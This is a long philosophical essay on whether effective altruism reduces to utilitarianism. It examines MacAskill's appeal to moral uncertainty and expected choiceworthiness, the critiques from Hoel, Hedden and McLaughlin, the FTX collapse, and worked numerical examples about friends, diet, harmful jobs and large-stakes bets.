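# Moral uncertainty as effective altruism's reply to the charge of utilitarianism

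## The charge of utilitarianism and the reply from moral uncertainty

Effective altruism is a movement and body of research that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to put them into practice. It took shape around 2010, largely through the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its members work mainly on global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, such as pandemics or a loss of control over advanced AI. Much of the inspiration came from the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that we have as much reason to save a child ten thousand miles away as to wade into a pond to save a drowning child.

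Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. It is a form of consequentialism, a family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes alone but disagree about what makes an outcome good. Everyday morality, by contrast, lets people favour their own children and projects. It also includes side constraints, which are moral rules, such as one against killing, that limit what a person may do even for good ends. A utilitarian may follow such a rule because doing so usually has the best results, but utilitarianism gives the rule no authority of its own, so a large enough benefit would in principle override it.

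Effective altruists compare charities by how much good each dollar does, as a utilitarian would, and critics have long treated the two outlooks as one. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, already rejected a picture of the movement as roughly utilitarianism applied to global poverty. MacAskill replies that he does not know which moral theory is true, so he gives some weight to several and acts on a compromise between them.

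### Hoel's dilemma

Pointing to Singer settles little, because a movement can outgrow the philosophy of the people who inspired it. *Why I am not an effective altruist*, an essay published in The Intrinsic Perspective in the summer of 2022 by Erik Hoel, a writer who works on the science of consciousness, made a stronger version of the charge. In one of Hoel's cases, a surgeon with five patients close to organ failure goes out at night, kills a healthy stranger and takes the organs. One person dies and five live, as in the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Many people would divert the trolley, but hardly anyone accepts what the surgeon does. Hoel concludes that utilitarian reasoning holds only locally, in small and simple cases, much as Newtonian physics works for cannonballs but fails for galaxies. Pushed further, it leads to what the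 philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live splendidly.

Hoel calls this tendency a poison that effective altruists can either swallow or dilute. Swallowing it means accepting whatever the theory implies. Hoel cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that some number of hiccups must be worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. Diluting it means adding exceptions, such as a community standard against causing harm or a ban on fanaticism. Hoel compares these to epicycles, the extra circles that Ptolemy added to earth-centred astronomy, and asks where the ban on fanaticism begins and ends. With enough exceptions, the doctrine shrinks to something like "help humanity", which almost nobody disputes. Hoel still prefers dilution, thinks the movement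 has already chosen it, and credits effective altruists with a lot of good.

The exceptions are a problem because they come from outside the theory. A utilitarian who condemns the surgeon simply because the killing is monstrous is relying on a judgment that utilitarianism does not supply, and needs to explain how far to rely on such judgments. A good reply to Hoel needs a reason for the exceptions other than embarrassment at what the theory implies without them.

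### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill co-wrote both *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) and *An Introduction to Utilitarianism* (2024). His reply starts from credence, a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. People have credences about facts. For example, a doctor may have a credence of 0.7 that a patient has one disease and 0.3 that it is another. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct. Someone who knew every fact about the surgeon's case, including all the consequences, could still be morally uncertain.

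In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (July 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked MacAskill whether a fondness for inefficient things made him a pluralist and not a utilitarian. Value pluralism is the view that the true morality contains several distinct sources of reasons, such as wellbeing, fairness and keeping promises. MacAskill said he was neither. He was most inclined to argue for utilitarianism in seminar rooms, because he thought academics underrated it. But he thought a variety of moral views deserved some degree of belief, and he wanted a compromise between them.

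"But that is pluralism, right?" Cowen replied. He said the true moral view could itself be a probabilistic mixture of the things that might matter, in which case pluralism taken one level up would cover everything MacAskill had said. MacAskill conceded most of this, agreeing that his position ended up looking very similar to pluralism because it also attends to different sorts of moral reasons. Later in the conversation he called it "meta pluralism". But he still saw one difference, which is that pluralists think moral reality is complex and messy, whereas he thinks the truth might be quite simple and we do not know what it is.

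A pluralist is like a doctor who prescribes two drugs because the patient has two diseases. MacAskill is more like a doctor who prescribes the same drugs because the patient has only one of the diseases and tests cannot yet show which. The second doctor chooses the doses partly by how likely each disease is, and expects to drop one drug when better tests arrive. Similarly, new arguments could move MacAskill's compromise a long way towards utilitarianism or away from it, while a pluralist has no particular reason to expect the balance to tip to one side.

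Cowen tested the compromise with a hypothetical war between humans and aliens. MacAskill thought the two sides were equally likely to build the better civilization, but Cowen offered to bet a thousand to one that MacAskill would still fight for the humans. MacAskill replied that he gave weight to both an impartial perspective, on which the aliens do as well as we do, and a partial one, which puts humans first. Together they favour the humans to some extent, though not by 10,000 to 1. Someone certain of utilitarianism would give weight only to the impartial perspective.

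Under moral uncertainty, Hoel's exceptions are the recommendations of other theories that may be true, and their weight depends on how likely those theories are. The choice then depends on the method used to convert credences into a decision. The best-known method picks the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory's verdict by one's credence in it.

In an April 2024 interview with Spencer Greenberg, published by Clearer Thinking as *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, MacAskill gave rough figures for his credences. He gave about 3% to utilitarianism and large shares to error theory, on which no moral view is correct, and to some moral view that nobody has thought of yet. Among positive moral views, he was split evenly between consequentialism and non-consequentialism.

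Utilitarianism's 3% understates its share of the credence that can guide a decision. Error theory recommends nothing, and nobody can follow a theory that nobody has thought of, so only the other known theories can guide decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that error theory and the undiscovered view together take 80% of the credence. The other known theories then share the remaining 20%, and utilitarianism's 3% is 15% of that share. If the even split holds among these theories, consequentialism as a whole has half of the 20%.

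MacAskill said he gave non-consequentialist views the other half of the weight because most people are not consequentialists and he did not think himself "way smarter in moral reasoning" than nearly everyone else. He was unsure that even a professor of the subject can have much expertise in it. Richard Yetter Chappell, a co-author of the utilitarianism textbook, also thinks MacAskill seems to give these views weight mainly because his peers disagree, and less because he finds the theories themselves credible. This explains how someone can defend utilitarianism in seminars and hardly believe it. It also means that the reply persuades only those who think disagreement should lower their confidence this far. Chappell faces the same disagreement but remains highly confident in something close to utilitarianism, and he defends effective altruism on other grounds.

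### Beneficentrism

Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, calls the movement's underlying philosophy beneficentrism, the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central life projects. Chappell also describes it as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits", since it neither requires people to maximize impartially in every part of their lives nor rejects constraints against harming some people to help others. Utilitarians believe that morality is fundamentally just beneficence, but other people can combine beneficence with special duties, virtues or side constraints and still be effective altruists.

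MacAskill's reply concerns what a person believes, while Chappell's concerns what the movement's principles imply and applies even to people who have no moral doubts. Someone certain that killing the innocent is always wrong can still ask which malaria charity saves the most lives.

Hoel would call this dilution, but the diluted principle is still contentious. The head of Oxfam GB said that the charity should not work only in countries where schooling is cheap, such as Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the same money would educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. Many decent people would resist that conclusion, so the principle behind it can hardly be empty.

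Beneficentrism is weaker as a description of how effective altruists behave. It doesn't specify how to weigh helping others against everything else that matters, so it fits both a person who gives away a tenth of their income and breaks no rules and a ruthless maximizer. It establishes that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, but not whether most of them are in practice. Chappell sets that question aside as sociology of limited philosophical interest, though the collapse of FTX had by then made it a public one.

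### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest funders. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student who described his upbringing as consequentialist, and they discussed earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job in order to donate much of the income. The exchange was valued at $40 billion at the end of 2021. In 2022 MacAskill advised the FTX foundation's Future Fund, unpaid. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but the money was not there, and more than a million people could not get theirs out. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

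Bankman-Fried seemed to have accepted the utilitarianism that Hoel had called poison. Months earlier, he had told Cowen that he would accept a double-or-nothing bet on the whole world, and he had said he meant to give away nearly all his wealth. MacAskill responded on Twitter that if those involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He added, "A clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning." He also cited passages from his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), including one in which he wrote that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when harm would bring about the best outcome.

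In Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, Justin Weinberg did not believe that MacAskill accepted that principle, at least in so simple a form, because anyone with MacAskill's training could quickly produce counterexamples. Weinberg granted that effective altruism is compatible with constraints in principle, but he thought it "utilitarian-like" in practice and found its departures from common-sense morality unsurprising. In objecting to the passage, he gives too little weight to the word "plausibly". A person can give a constraint substantial credence, and act on it, without believing it outright. The tweet is harder to reconcile with MacAskill's doubts, since strong opposition is much firmer than an even split between consequentialism and its rivals would suggest.

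Schliesser (2022), in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, complained instead that MacAskill would learn no serious lesson because he blamed Bankman-Fried's integrity and not "the underlying tool". In Schliesser's telling, utilitarians always attribute past disasters to misguided practitioners or false beliefs, and never ask whether something in utilitarian thought makes its users dangerous, although the tradition has had a part in coercive eugenics and imperialism. Schliesser did not claim that utilitarianism had caused the fraud.

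Bankman-Fried's own words are ambiguous. He agreed with the journalist Kelsey Piper that "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and some readers took this to mean that he had only pretended to be an effective altruist. The philosopher Eden Lin, commenting on Weinberg's post, thought the front was instead Bankman-Fried's earlier statement that one should not do unethical things for the greater good, which Piper had just reminded him of. A sincere utilitarian could also have admitted that such a statement was a front. Weinberg called Lin's reading plausible, while other commenters disputed it.

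MacAskill said little in public during a law firm's investigation, and he gave his fullest account to Greenberg in 2024. He doubted that a utilitarian calculation motivated the fraud, because its expected results were terrible by utilitarian standards too, and because Eugene Soltes found in *Why They Do It* that white-collar criminals rarely weigh costs and benefits carefully. MacAskill did worry about indirect influences such as moral licensing, in which a good deed leaves people feeling entitled to a bad one. He also argued that even a complete consequentialist should respect side constraints, because anyone whose calculation favours a grave wrong has almost certainly made a mistake.

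That last argument goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, and a utilitarian can accept all of it, so it doesn't distinguish MacAskill from the utilitarians. It also didn't restrain Bankman-Fried, who knew it well. Before FTX existed, when someone on Facebook shared an essay by Yudkowsky making the same case, he commented that it was obvious. Moral uncertainty supports the constraints in a second way, by giving weight to theories on which fraud is wrong whatever it funds, and a clever calculation of the benefits cannot remove that support.

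MacAskill partly accepted the charge against the movement as a whole. Greenberg had noticed that younger effective altruists often sound like eager utilitarians, while senior ones talk about uncertainty and constraints. MacAskill agreed that many members, "even most", are sympathetic to consequentialism. He said effective altruists had too often mentioned side constraints as an afterthought, and he wanted those constraints "front and center".

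### MacAskill's statements in 2025 and 2026

The reply has not changed in substance. In November 2025 MacAskill told Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that people confuse the movement's basic ideas with "more controversial ideas like utilitarianism", which is closer to Chappell's defence than to his own. He advised against careers that are seriously unethical by common-sense standards, and attributed what happened at FTX to the corrupting effects of power and success and to a lack of oversight. In March 2026, on Singer and de Lazari Radek's podcast *Lives Well Lived*, Singer asked him how confident he was in any particular moral theory. MacAskill said that if he had to pick, he would choose "something like classical utilitarianism", but that his credence in it was "very low". He had quite a lot of credence in nihilism and thought it very likely that nobody had yet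 found the correct view.

His thinking about which outcomes are best has changed more. In 2022 he told Cowen that the repugnant conclusion was the least bad of the counterintuitive conclusions one has to accept in population ethics, the study of how to value worlds with different numbers of people. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (April 2026), he still found "fairly strong arguments" for ranking outcomes by total wellbeing, but listed four sets of implications that he finds very unintuitive. One is that the best use of a fixed stock of resources would be to fill the world with identical copies of a few beings. He proposes that near-duplicate experiences add less and less value, so that variety matters for its own sake and the repugnant conclusion no longer follows. He does not ask readers to believe the view outright. The view also covers only which outcomes are better, not whether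 a person may do harm to bring them about. On that question, MacAskill still relies on the credence he gives to theories other than utilitarianism.

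## How acting on several moral theories at once departs from utilitarianism

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the method of picking the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, under the name of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Choiceworthiness is how strongly a given moral theory favours an option, all its reasons considered. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option A, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

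EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if that theory is true. If the results of A are uncertain too, CW₁(A) is already an average over the possible results, weighted by their probability.

In one of the book's cases, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, while half each would give both of them 49. Susan is sure that she should maximize total welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 on both views, and giving everything to Charlotte scores 0 or 100, so each option averages 50. Splitting the vial scores 49 or 98,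 an average of 73.5. Under the rule, Susan should therefore split it, even though she is certain that this is not the best option, since one view slightly favours giving it all to Anne and the other slightly favours giving it all to Charlotte.

A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory one finds most likely. This rule would never have Susan split the vial, and its results depend on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose Tracy has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Utilitarianism is the theory she finds most likely, so she would have to act on it despite being 98% sure that it is false. MacAskill, who has a 3% credence in utilitarianism, would also have to act on it if someone divided the other theories finely enough.

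### The analogy with factual risk

The main argument for MEC is that people already handle uncertainty about facts in this way. In the book's example, Julia is deciding whether to speed round a blind corner. She thinks it unlikely that anyone is crossing the road, but if someone is, she will injure them severely, and if she slows down she will only get to work a little late. Nearly everyone agrees that she should slow down. If the injury is, say, 10,000 times as bad as the delay, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone is ten times too high. Harry's choice of dinner has the same structure. He thinks it unlikely that animals matter morally, but if he eats meat and is mistaken, he does something gravely wrong, and if he eats a vegetarian meal he loses only a little enjoyment.

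One objection is that there is a real chance of a pedestrian round the corner, whereas a moral theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is a 7. The digit is also fixed by necessity, but a person who has not worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and pay up to ten cents for the bet. In their second example, Sophie is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If only factual doubt counted, she might have to spend a lot of effort classifying her doubt before she could order dinner, which seems absurd.

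### Whether false moral views should carry weight

Several philosophers reject the analogy. They hold that what people ought to do depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral theory is true, but not on their moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism. Externalism would undercut MacAskill's reply to the charge of utilitarianism. If utilitarianism were true, he ought to act as a utilitarian, however little he believed it, and he would be mistaken to give weight to other theories.

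Brian Weatherson objects to the motives of people who hedge between moral theories. Good people care about honesty, fairness and their friends' welfare, but a person who hedges seems to care about avoiding wrongness as such, whatever it turns out to be, and Weatherson thinks this is a kind of fetish. Elizabeth Harman's objection is about blame. In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty* (2015), she considers someone who believes an act is required, though not very important, and who also thinks it might be deeply wrong. Harman says this person should go ahead if the act is in fact required, even though it is natural to say they should hold back. Otherwise, she argues, believing a false moral view would excuse people for what they do.

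In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden argues that none of our reasons for making allowance for factual ignorance clearly carries over to moral ignorance. Suppose you give a friend with a headache pills that you justifiably take for painkillers, and they turn out to be rat poison. We make allowance for your ignorance because you could not have known, you needed advice you could use, and you are not to blame. But if the basic moral truths are a priori, meaning knowable by reflection alone, then everyone can in principle know them. And even if moral ignorance does excuse people, there need not be a special "ought" to go with the excuse. A brutal upbringing can make a violent man less blameworthy, but it does not follow that he ought, in any sense, to have been violent.

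MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person cares about her friends for their own sake and also about whether she is acting wrongly, because otherwise she would have no reason to change when she discovers that she is. Weatherson himself allows that one may avoid an act because it might be cowardly. But then someone who cannot tell whether machismo is a virtue or a vice has a reason to choose an act of compassion instead, which is already hedging. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not free anyone from blame, so Hitler would be guilty even if he sincerely believed he was doing right. Susan is different because she has weighed all the evidence she can get and has chosen the option that avoids a serious wrong.

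The pi example also helps against Hedden. Anyone can in principle calculate the thousandth digit, but a person who has not done so would still be foolish to bet as if they had. *The Best Case for Uncertaintism* (2013), a blog post prompted by a talk of Harman's, similarly suggests that the basic truths of ethics may be a priori and still so far from obvious that we should spread our credence over several views. Hedden calls his case tentative. The externalists may well be right that in one important sense Susan ought to do whatever the true theory recommends. But she has to use the vial before she knows which theory that is, and their advice does not help her decide how.

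### Friends, the badly off, art and nature

Someone who leans towards utilitarianism but hedges across moral theories will depart from it in some predictable ways. In their chapter on practical ethics, MacAskill and colleagues observe that on some plausible views the welfare of one's family and friends counts for more than that of strangers, and on others it counts equally, but almost nobody thinks that strangers count for more. An average of these views must therefore give family and friends some extra weight. The same reasoning favours benefits to the badly off over equal benefits to the well off, and relieving suffering over promoting happiness. It also favours preserving great art and unspoilt nature, since some views value these apart from anyone's enjoyment of them and no reasonable view treats their existence as bad in itself. Someone who hedges would therefore pay something to preserve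 a painting that nobody will ever see, which a committed utilitarian would not do.

How large the extra weight is depends on the credences. Suppose someone has 80% credence in an impartial view, on which a friend and a stranger each count as 1, and 20% credence in a view on which a stranger counts as 1 and a friend as 3. The friend's expected weight is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

This person should save the friend over one stranger, since 1.4 is more than 1, but should save two strangers over the friend, since 1.4 is less than 2. A utilitarian would be indifferent between the friend and one stranger, and someone certain of the partial view would save the friend in both cases. Averaging the theories changes how much each person counts, but it does not create a rule against abandoning friends, and a large enough number of strangers will always outweigh the friend. Only a theory that already contains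 a prohibition can bring one into the calculation, and if the theory gives that prohibition a finite weight, a large enough benefit can still outweigh it in the average.

Although hedging moves Singer's followers towards common sense in the argument about friends, it can also make ordinary people act more like utilitarians. Most people do not accept Singer's claim that failing to give to distant strangers is as wrong as leaving a child to drown, but few can rule it out. MacAskill and colleagues work out roughly how much credence in the claim would be enough to require giving. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2016 that donating about $3,200 would do as much good as saving a young child's life. By common-sense standards, it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save $3,200, and it would still seem wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. So if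 Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away would be if he is wrong. Someone with a credence of 10% or more in his view should therefore give. At a one-in-a-hundred chance of rescue the intuition is less clear, so someone with less than 1% credence may be free to keep the money.

These arguments can also conflict. The case for vegetarianism is less simple than it looked, because some moral views may forbid it. Buying beef leads farmers to raise more cattle, and if cattle have fairly happy lives, a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare may think it wrong not to buy it. A strict diet also takes time and money. If it costs even $1.53 a week more than eating whatever is cheapest, then over forty years it uses up the $3,200 that could have saved a child. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that acting under moral uncertainty still requires deciding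 how plausible each view is.

### Comparing the stakes of different theories

The friend example assumed that a stranger counts as 1 on both views. One could instead suppose that the friend counts as 1 on both, and that a stranger counts as only a third on the partial view. The stranger's expected weight is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.87, so the friend counts about 1.15 times as much as a stranger instead of 1.4. The partial view ranks every choice between friends and strangers the same way in both versions, which differ only in the intertheoretic comparison, the judgment of how much is at stake on one theory relative to another.

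Here the difference is small, but in the book's example about eating chicken it reverses the verdict. Suppose ordinary morality counts a unit of human welfare as 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare as 1. On this scale, Harry's enjoyment of a chicken dinner is worth 100 and the harm to the bird is 1, so eating chicken scores 99. A vegetarian dinner, which he enjoys less, scores 10. A theory on which all animals are equal could raise the value of animal welfare to the human level, making the harm to the bird 10,000. Or it could lower the value of human welfare to the animal level, which would leave the harm at 1 and reduce Harry's enjoyment of the chicken to 0.01.

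| Harry's option | Ordinary morality | All animals equal: animals raised | All animals equal: humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Eat nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions of equality imply that Harry should not eat the chicken, but they can lead to different choices under MEC. If he divides his credence between ordinary morality and the version that raises animals, he should eat vegetarian once his credence in equality passes about 0.9%. If the alternative is the version that lowers humans, he should keep eating chicken until his credence in equality reaches about 98.9%. At even odds, MEC gives chicken −4,900.5 and the vegetarian meal 10 in the first case, and about 49 and 5 in the second.

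MacAskill and colleagues treat the two versions as separate theories, so that Harry can have some credence in each. This is reasonable, but it gives most of the influence to the version with the higher stakes. If Harry has 98% credence in ordinary morality and 1% in each version of equality, his 1% credence in the first version is enough to make vegetarian food the choice he should make. Letting such a small credence settle a choice risks swamping, in which an unlikely theory dominates because so much would be at stake if it were true.

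One principled way to make these comparisons is to find something that both theories value equally. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both. But for Harry, either human or animal welfare could be the value held equal. Another approach rescales the theories by a statistical rule, as variance voting does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories may not fit on a numerical scale at all, since Kantian ethics, for example, gives no measure of how many times worse murder is than lying. Hedden thinks these problems cannot be solved, and his objection is stronger here than on the meaning of "ought". The chicken example shows that two people with the same credences can follow MEC correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because nothing in their theories fixes the exchange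 rate.

### Harmful jobs

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, the founders of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied moral uncertainty to career choice in its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. The article first appeared in June 2017, and the current version mentions the charges against Bankman-Fried, so they have revised it since FTX collapsed. Its default rule is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even if the overall benefits seem greater. For similar reasons, it advises against doing things within a job that common sense regards as very wrong, such as committing fraud while earning to give.

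MacAskill and Todd give five reasons against taking a harmful job, and moral uncertainty is part of the fourth. They say that 100% confidence in any view would be "crazy", so even people who think that only consequences matter should allow for the chance that such a job is seriously wrong. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 25.9% chose deontology (on which duties and rights limit what we may do for good ends), 18.2% chose virtue ethics and 32.3% gave another answer. The fourth reason also includes a practical point about staying on good terms with people who hold other moral views. The first reason is that a harmful job may violate rights. A utilitarian could accept the other three: the job may do hidden damage to one's character and reputation, people tend to overestimate the benefits, and there is usually a harmless alternative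 that is nearly as good.

The rule has exceptions. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers, and hardly anyone thinks he should have refused. From their reading of the philosophical literature, MacAskill and Todd estimate that many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large. More consequentialist readers might accept 10 times, and more deontological ones might require over 1,000. If the harm is a side effect rather than the means to the benefit, 2 to 5 times may be enough. When the benefits are between 1 and 100 times as large as the harm, they advise asking whether the job uses people as a means, harms them without their consent, exploits them or is unjust. If any of these is true, it is probably best to turn the job down.

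MEC would give somewhat different figures. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a utilitarian view, on which a harm counts as 1, and a view on which it counts as 100 because it breaks a moral rule. If both views value the benefits equally, the harm has an expected weight of 50.5, and the job is acceptable if the benefits are more than 50.5 times as large as the harm. The 100-fold threshold is about twice as strict, which is sensible when people tend to overestimate how much good they will do.

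The article's main case falls almost exactly between the two. A person in finance earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which 80,000 Hours estimates does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans. It estimates that an average finance job does about $42,000 to $70,000 of harm a year, so the benefits are more than 50 times as large. MacAskill and Todd do not think this ratio is clearly high enough to settle whether the job is acceptable, and they also consider how the job causes harm. They accept trading against wealthy investors who understand the risks, but not selling people mortgages they probably cannot afford while hiding the danger, however much of the commission goes to charity.

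## Whether very large stakes bring utilitarianism back

In the example of the harmful job, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) allowed the job once the benefits were more than 50.5 times as large as the harm. A critic could conclude that MEC has the same form as utilitarianism, because it adds everything up and lets a large enough gain outweigh any finite wrong. The critic could also conclude that MEC's verdicts become utilitarian as the stakes rise.

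MacAskill can accept most of the first conclusion. MEC adds up reasons of every kind, including reasons to keep promises and respect rights, while a utilitarian adds up only wellbeing. MEC is modelled on expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in that theory the number assigned to an outcome can reflect who acts and how, as well as how good the results are. The second conclusion would be more damaging, because a compromise that follows utilitarianism whenever enough is at stake would fail in the cases that worry critics most.

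### The price of a prohibition

Suppose someone gives 80% credence to a view on which killing one person is as bad as losing 1,000 lives, however many people the killing would save. The other 20% goes to utilitarianism. Killing one person to save N others then scores −1,000 on the first view and N − 1 on the second, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. MEC favours the killing only if

0.2 × (N − 1) > 0.8 × 1,000

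so N has to exceed 4,001. Hoel's surgeon, who saves only five, falls far short. If the credence in utilitarianism is only 1%, N has to exceed 99,001. A lower credence raises the threshold, but any credence above zero leaves one.

The threshold is lower if the first view also counts the people saved. In the encyclopedia's model of such a view, killing someone is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and the same 80/20 split permits the killing once it saves 801 people. Large enough stakes can also outweigh an absolute prohibition. The encyclopedia describes a theory on which saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person scores −1,000. Someone certain of this theory would never knowingly kill one person to save others. Someone with 20% credence in utilitarianism, measured on the same scale, would do so once the number of lives saved reached a threshold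 somewhere between 3,600 and 4,000.

Large stakes alone do not make MEC's verdict utilitarian, however. If the number of people killed rises along with the number saved, the verdict depends on the ratio between them. Killing a million people to save a billion saves only 1,000 for each person killed, so MEC still forbids it at 20% credence, though a utilitarian would approve. MEC eventually permits a wrong if the wrong stays the same size while the benefit keeps growing, as with a single fraud that would pay to protect billions of future people.

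### McLaughlin's argument

Peter McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, argues that the problem is much more general. He takes the core of the argument from Cowen's *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996). It shows that four claims cannot all be true:

1. The correct moral theory has universal domain, meaning that it can rank any two possible options.
2. Utility, such as people's wellbeing, is one of the things that matter.
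3. Other things matter too, and sometimes no amount of extra utility would outweigh them.
4. Extra utility never fades to nothing in importance, however much of it there already is.

Suppose option A is far better than option B in every respect except perhaps utility, and we keep adding utility to B while leaving everything else alone. The first claim implies that the theory can compare A and B at every step. If B eventually overtakes A, utility has outweighed everything else, which contradicts the third claim. If A stays ahead forever, the additions must be shrinking so fast that their total never passes some ceiling, which contradicts the fourth. Ordinary diminishing returns are not enough to keep A ahead, because additions worth 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually add up to more than any limit. The additions would have to shrink faster, like 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which never add up to more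 than 2.

For example, suppose A is a small population living in bliss and B is a world full of torment. If we add to B a vast and growing number of lives that each contain one faintly pleasant minute, either B eventually becomes the better world or further lives stop counting. Effective altruists can hardly accept the second option, because they insist that numbers matter. In his 2026 proposal about near-duplicate experiences, MacAskill lets value fade in one special case, but he does not claim that large numbers in general stop mattering.

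McLaughlin then applies the argument to moral uncertainty. A method for combining moral theories also weighs different values and ranks options, so it faces the same choice, as the killing example shows for MEC.

### A bet on the whole world

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen offered MacAskill the bet that Bankman-Fried had accepted. There is a 51% chance that the world doubles, including its future, and a 49% chance that everything disappears. If the world is worth 1, accepting has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Someone who maximizes expected wellbeing should therefore accept the bet each time it is offered. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

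MacAskill's intuition was to refuse. He would rather have one galaxy full of bliss than a fifty-fifty gamble for all 20 billion galaxies within reach. But he thought this hard to defend, because it implies that the future is already close to the highest value anything could have. He added that he would need the probabilities to be "quite a bit wider" because he gives weight to many moral views. Cowen offered odds of 90/10, with the gamble played 200 times.

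Suppose someone splits their credence equally between a view on which losing the world is as bad as doubling it is good and a view on which losing it is ten times as bad. The expected weight of the loss is then 5.5 times that of the gain, so they should accept a bet only if the chance of winning is above 5.5/6.5, or about 85%. They refuse Cowen's first bet and accept his second. Moral uncertainty has raised the odds they require, but if the stakes on both views grow with the size of the world, they accept the second bet every time it is offered, and the chance that anything survives 200 rounds is about 1 in 1.4 billion.

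An absolute prohibition would not help much either. McLaughlin grants that his argument assumes finite numbers and so does not apply to an infinitely serious wrong. But a ban on murder or lying does not obviously cover Cowen's bet. A ban on every choice that puts lives at risk would cover it, but would also forbid most of what people do.

Cowen's own solution was to reserve utilitarian reasoning for middle-sized questions such as rent control and tariffs. MacAskill found this ad hoc. He asked whether, if ten lives outweigh one, the reasoning fails at a thousand lives, a million or a billion. He was more inclined to blame the way expected value theory handles tiny probabilities of enormous value, though he conceded that a 51% chance is not tiny. Cowen replied that the repugnant conclusion involves no probabilities.

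### Large populations

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), show a similar effect among rival ways of valuing populations. The Total View ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and Critical Level views count only the amount by which each life's wellbeing exceeds some fixed level. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximizing expected moral value pushes a person towards the options these views rank highest, even if the person has little credence in them.

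One of Hedden's examples, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, shows how little credence in the Total View can be enough to decide a choice. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Suppose each person starts with one unit of happiness, and a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness. The policy then gains 6 billion units on the Total View and loses half a unit on the Average View, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. A credence of about one in 12 billion in the Total View is enough to favor the policy. Hedden calls this result crazy, but Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept it.

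The figure depends on the exchange rate between the views. If the rate were set instead so that both views gave the same value to changes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the Average View would determine almost every real choice. But whatever the rate, a large enough increase in population outweighs a given fall in average happiness, and the Total View then determines the choice.

Even certainty in the Average View may not prevent this. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers a large background population that our choices cannot affect. Say that it contains X people with average wellbeing b, and we can add n people with wellbeing w. The average changes by

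n × (w − b) / (X + n)

When X is very large, this is almost exactly n × (w − b) / X, so doubling the number of people added doubles the effect. The Average View then ranks our options as a Critical Level view would, with b as the critical level. The paper argues that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter.

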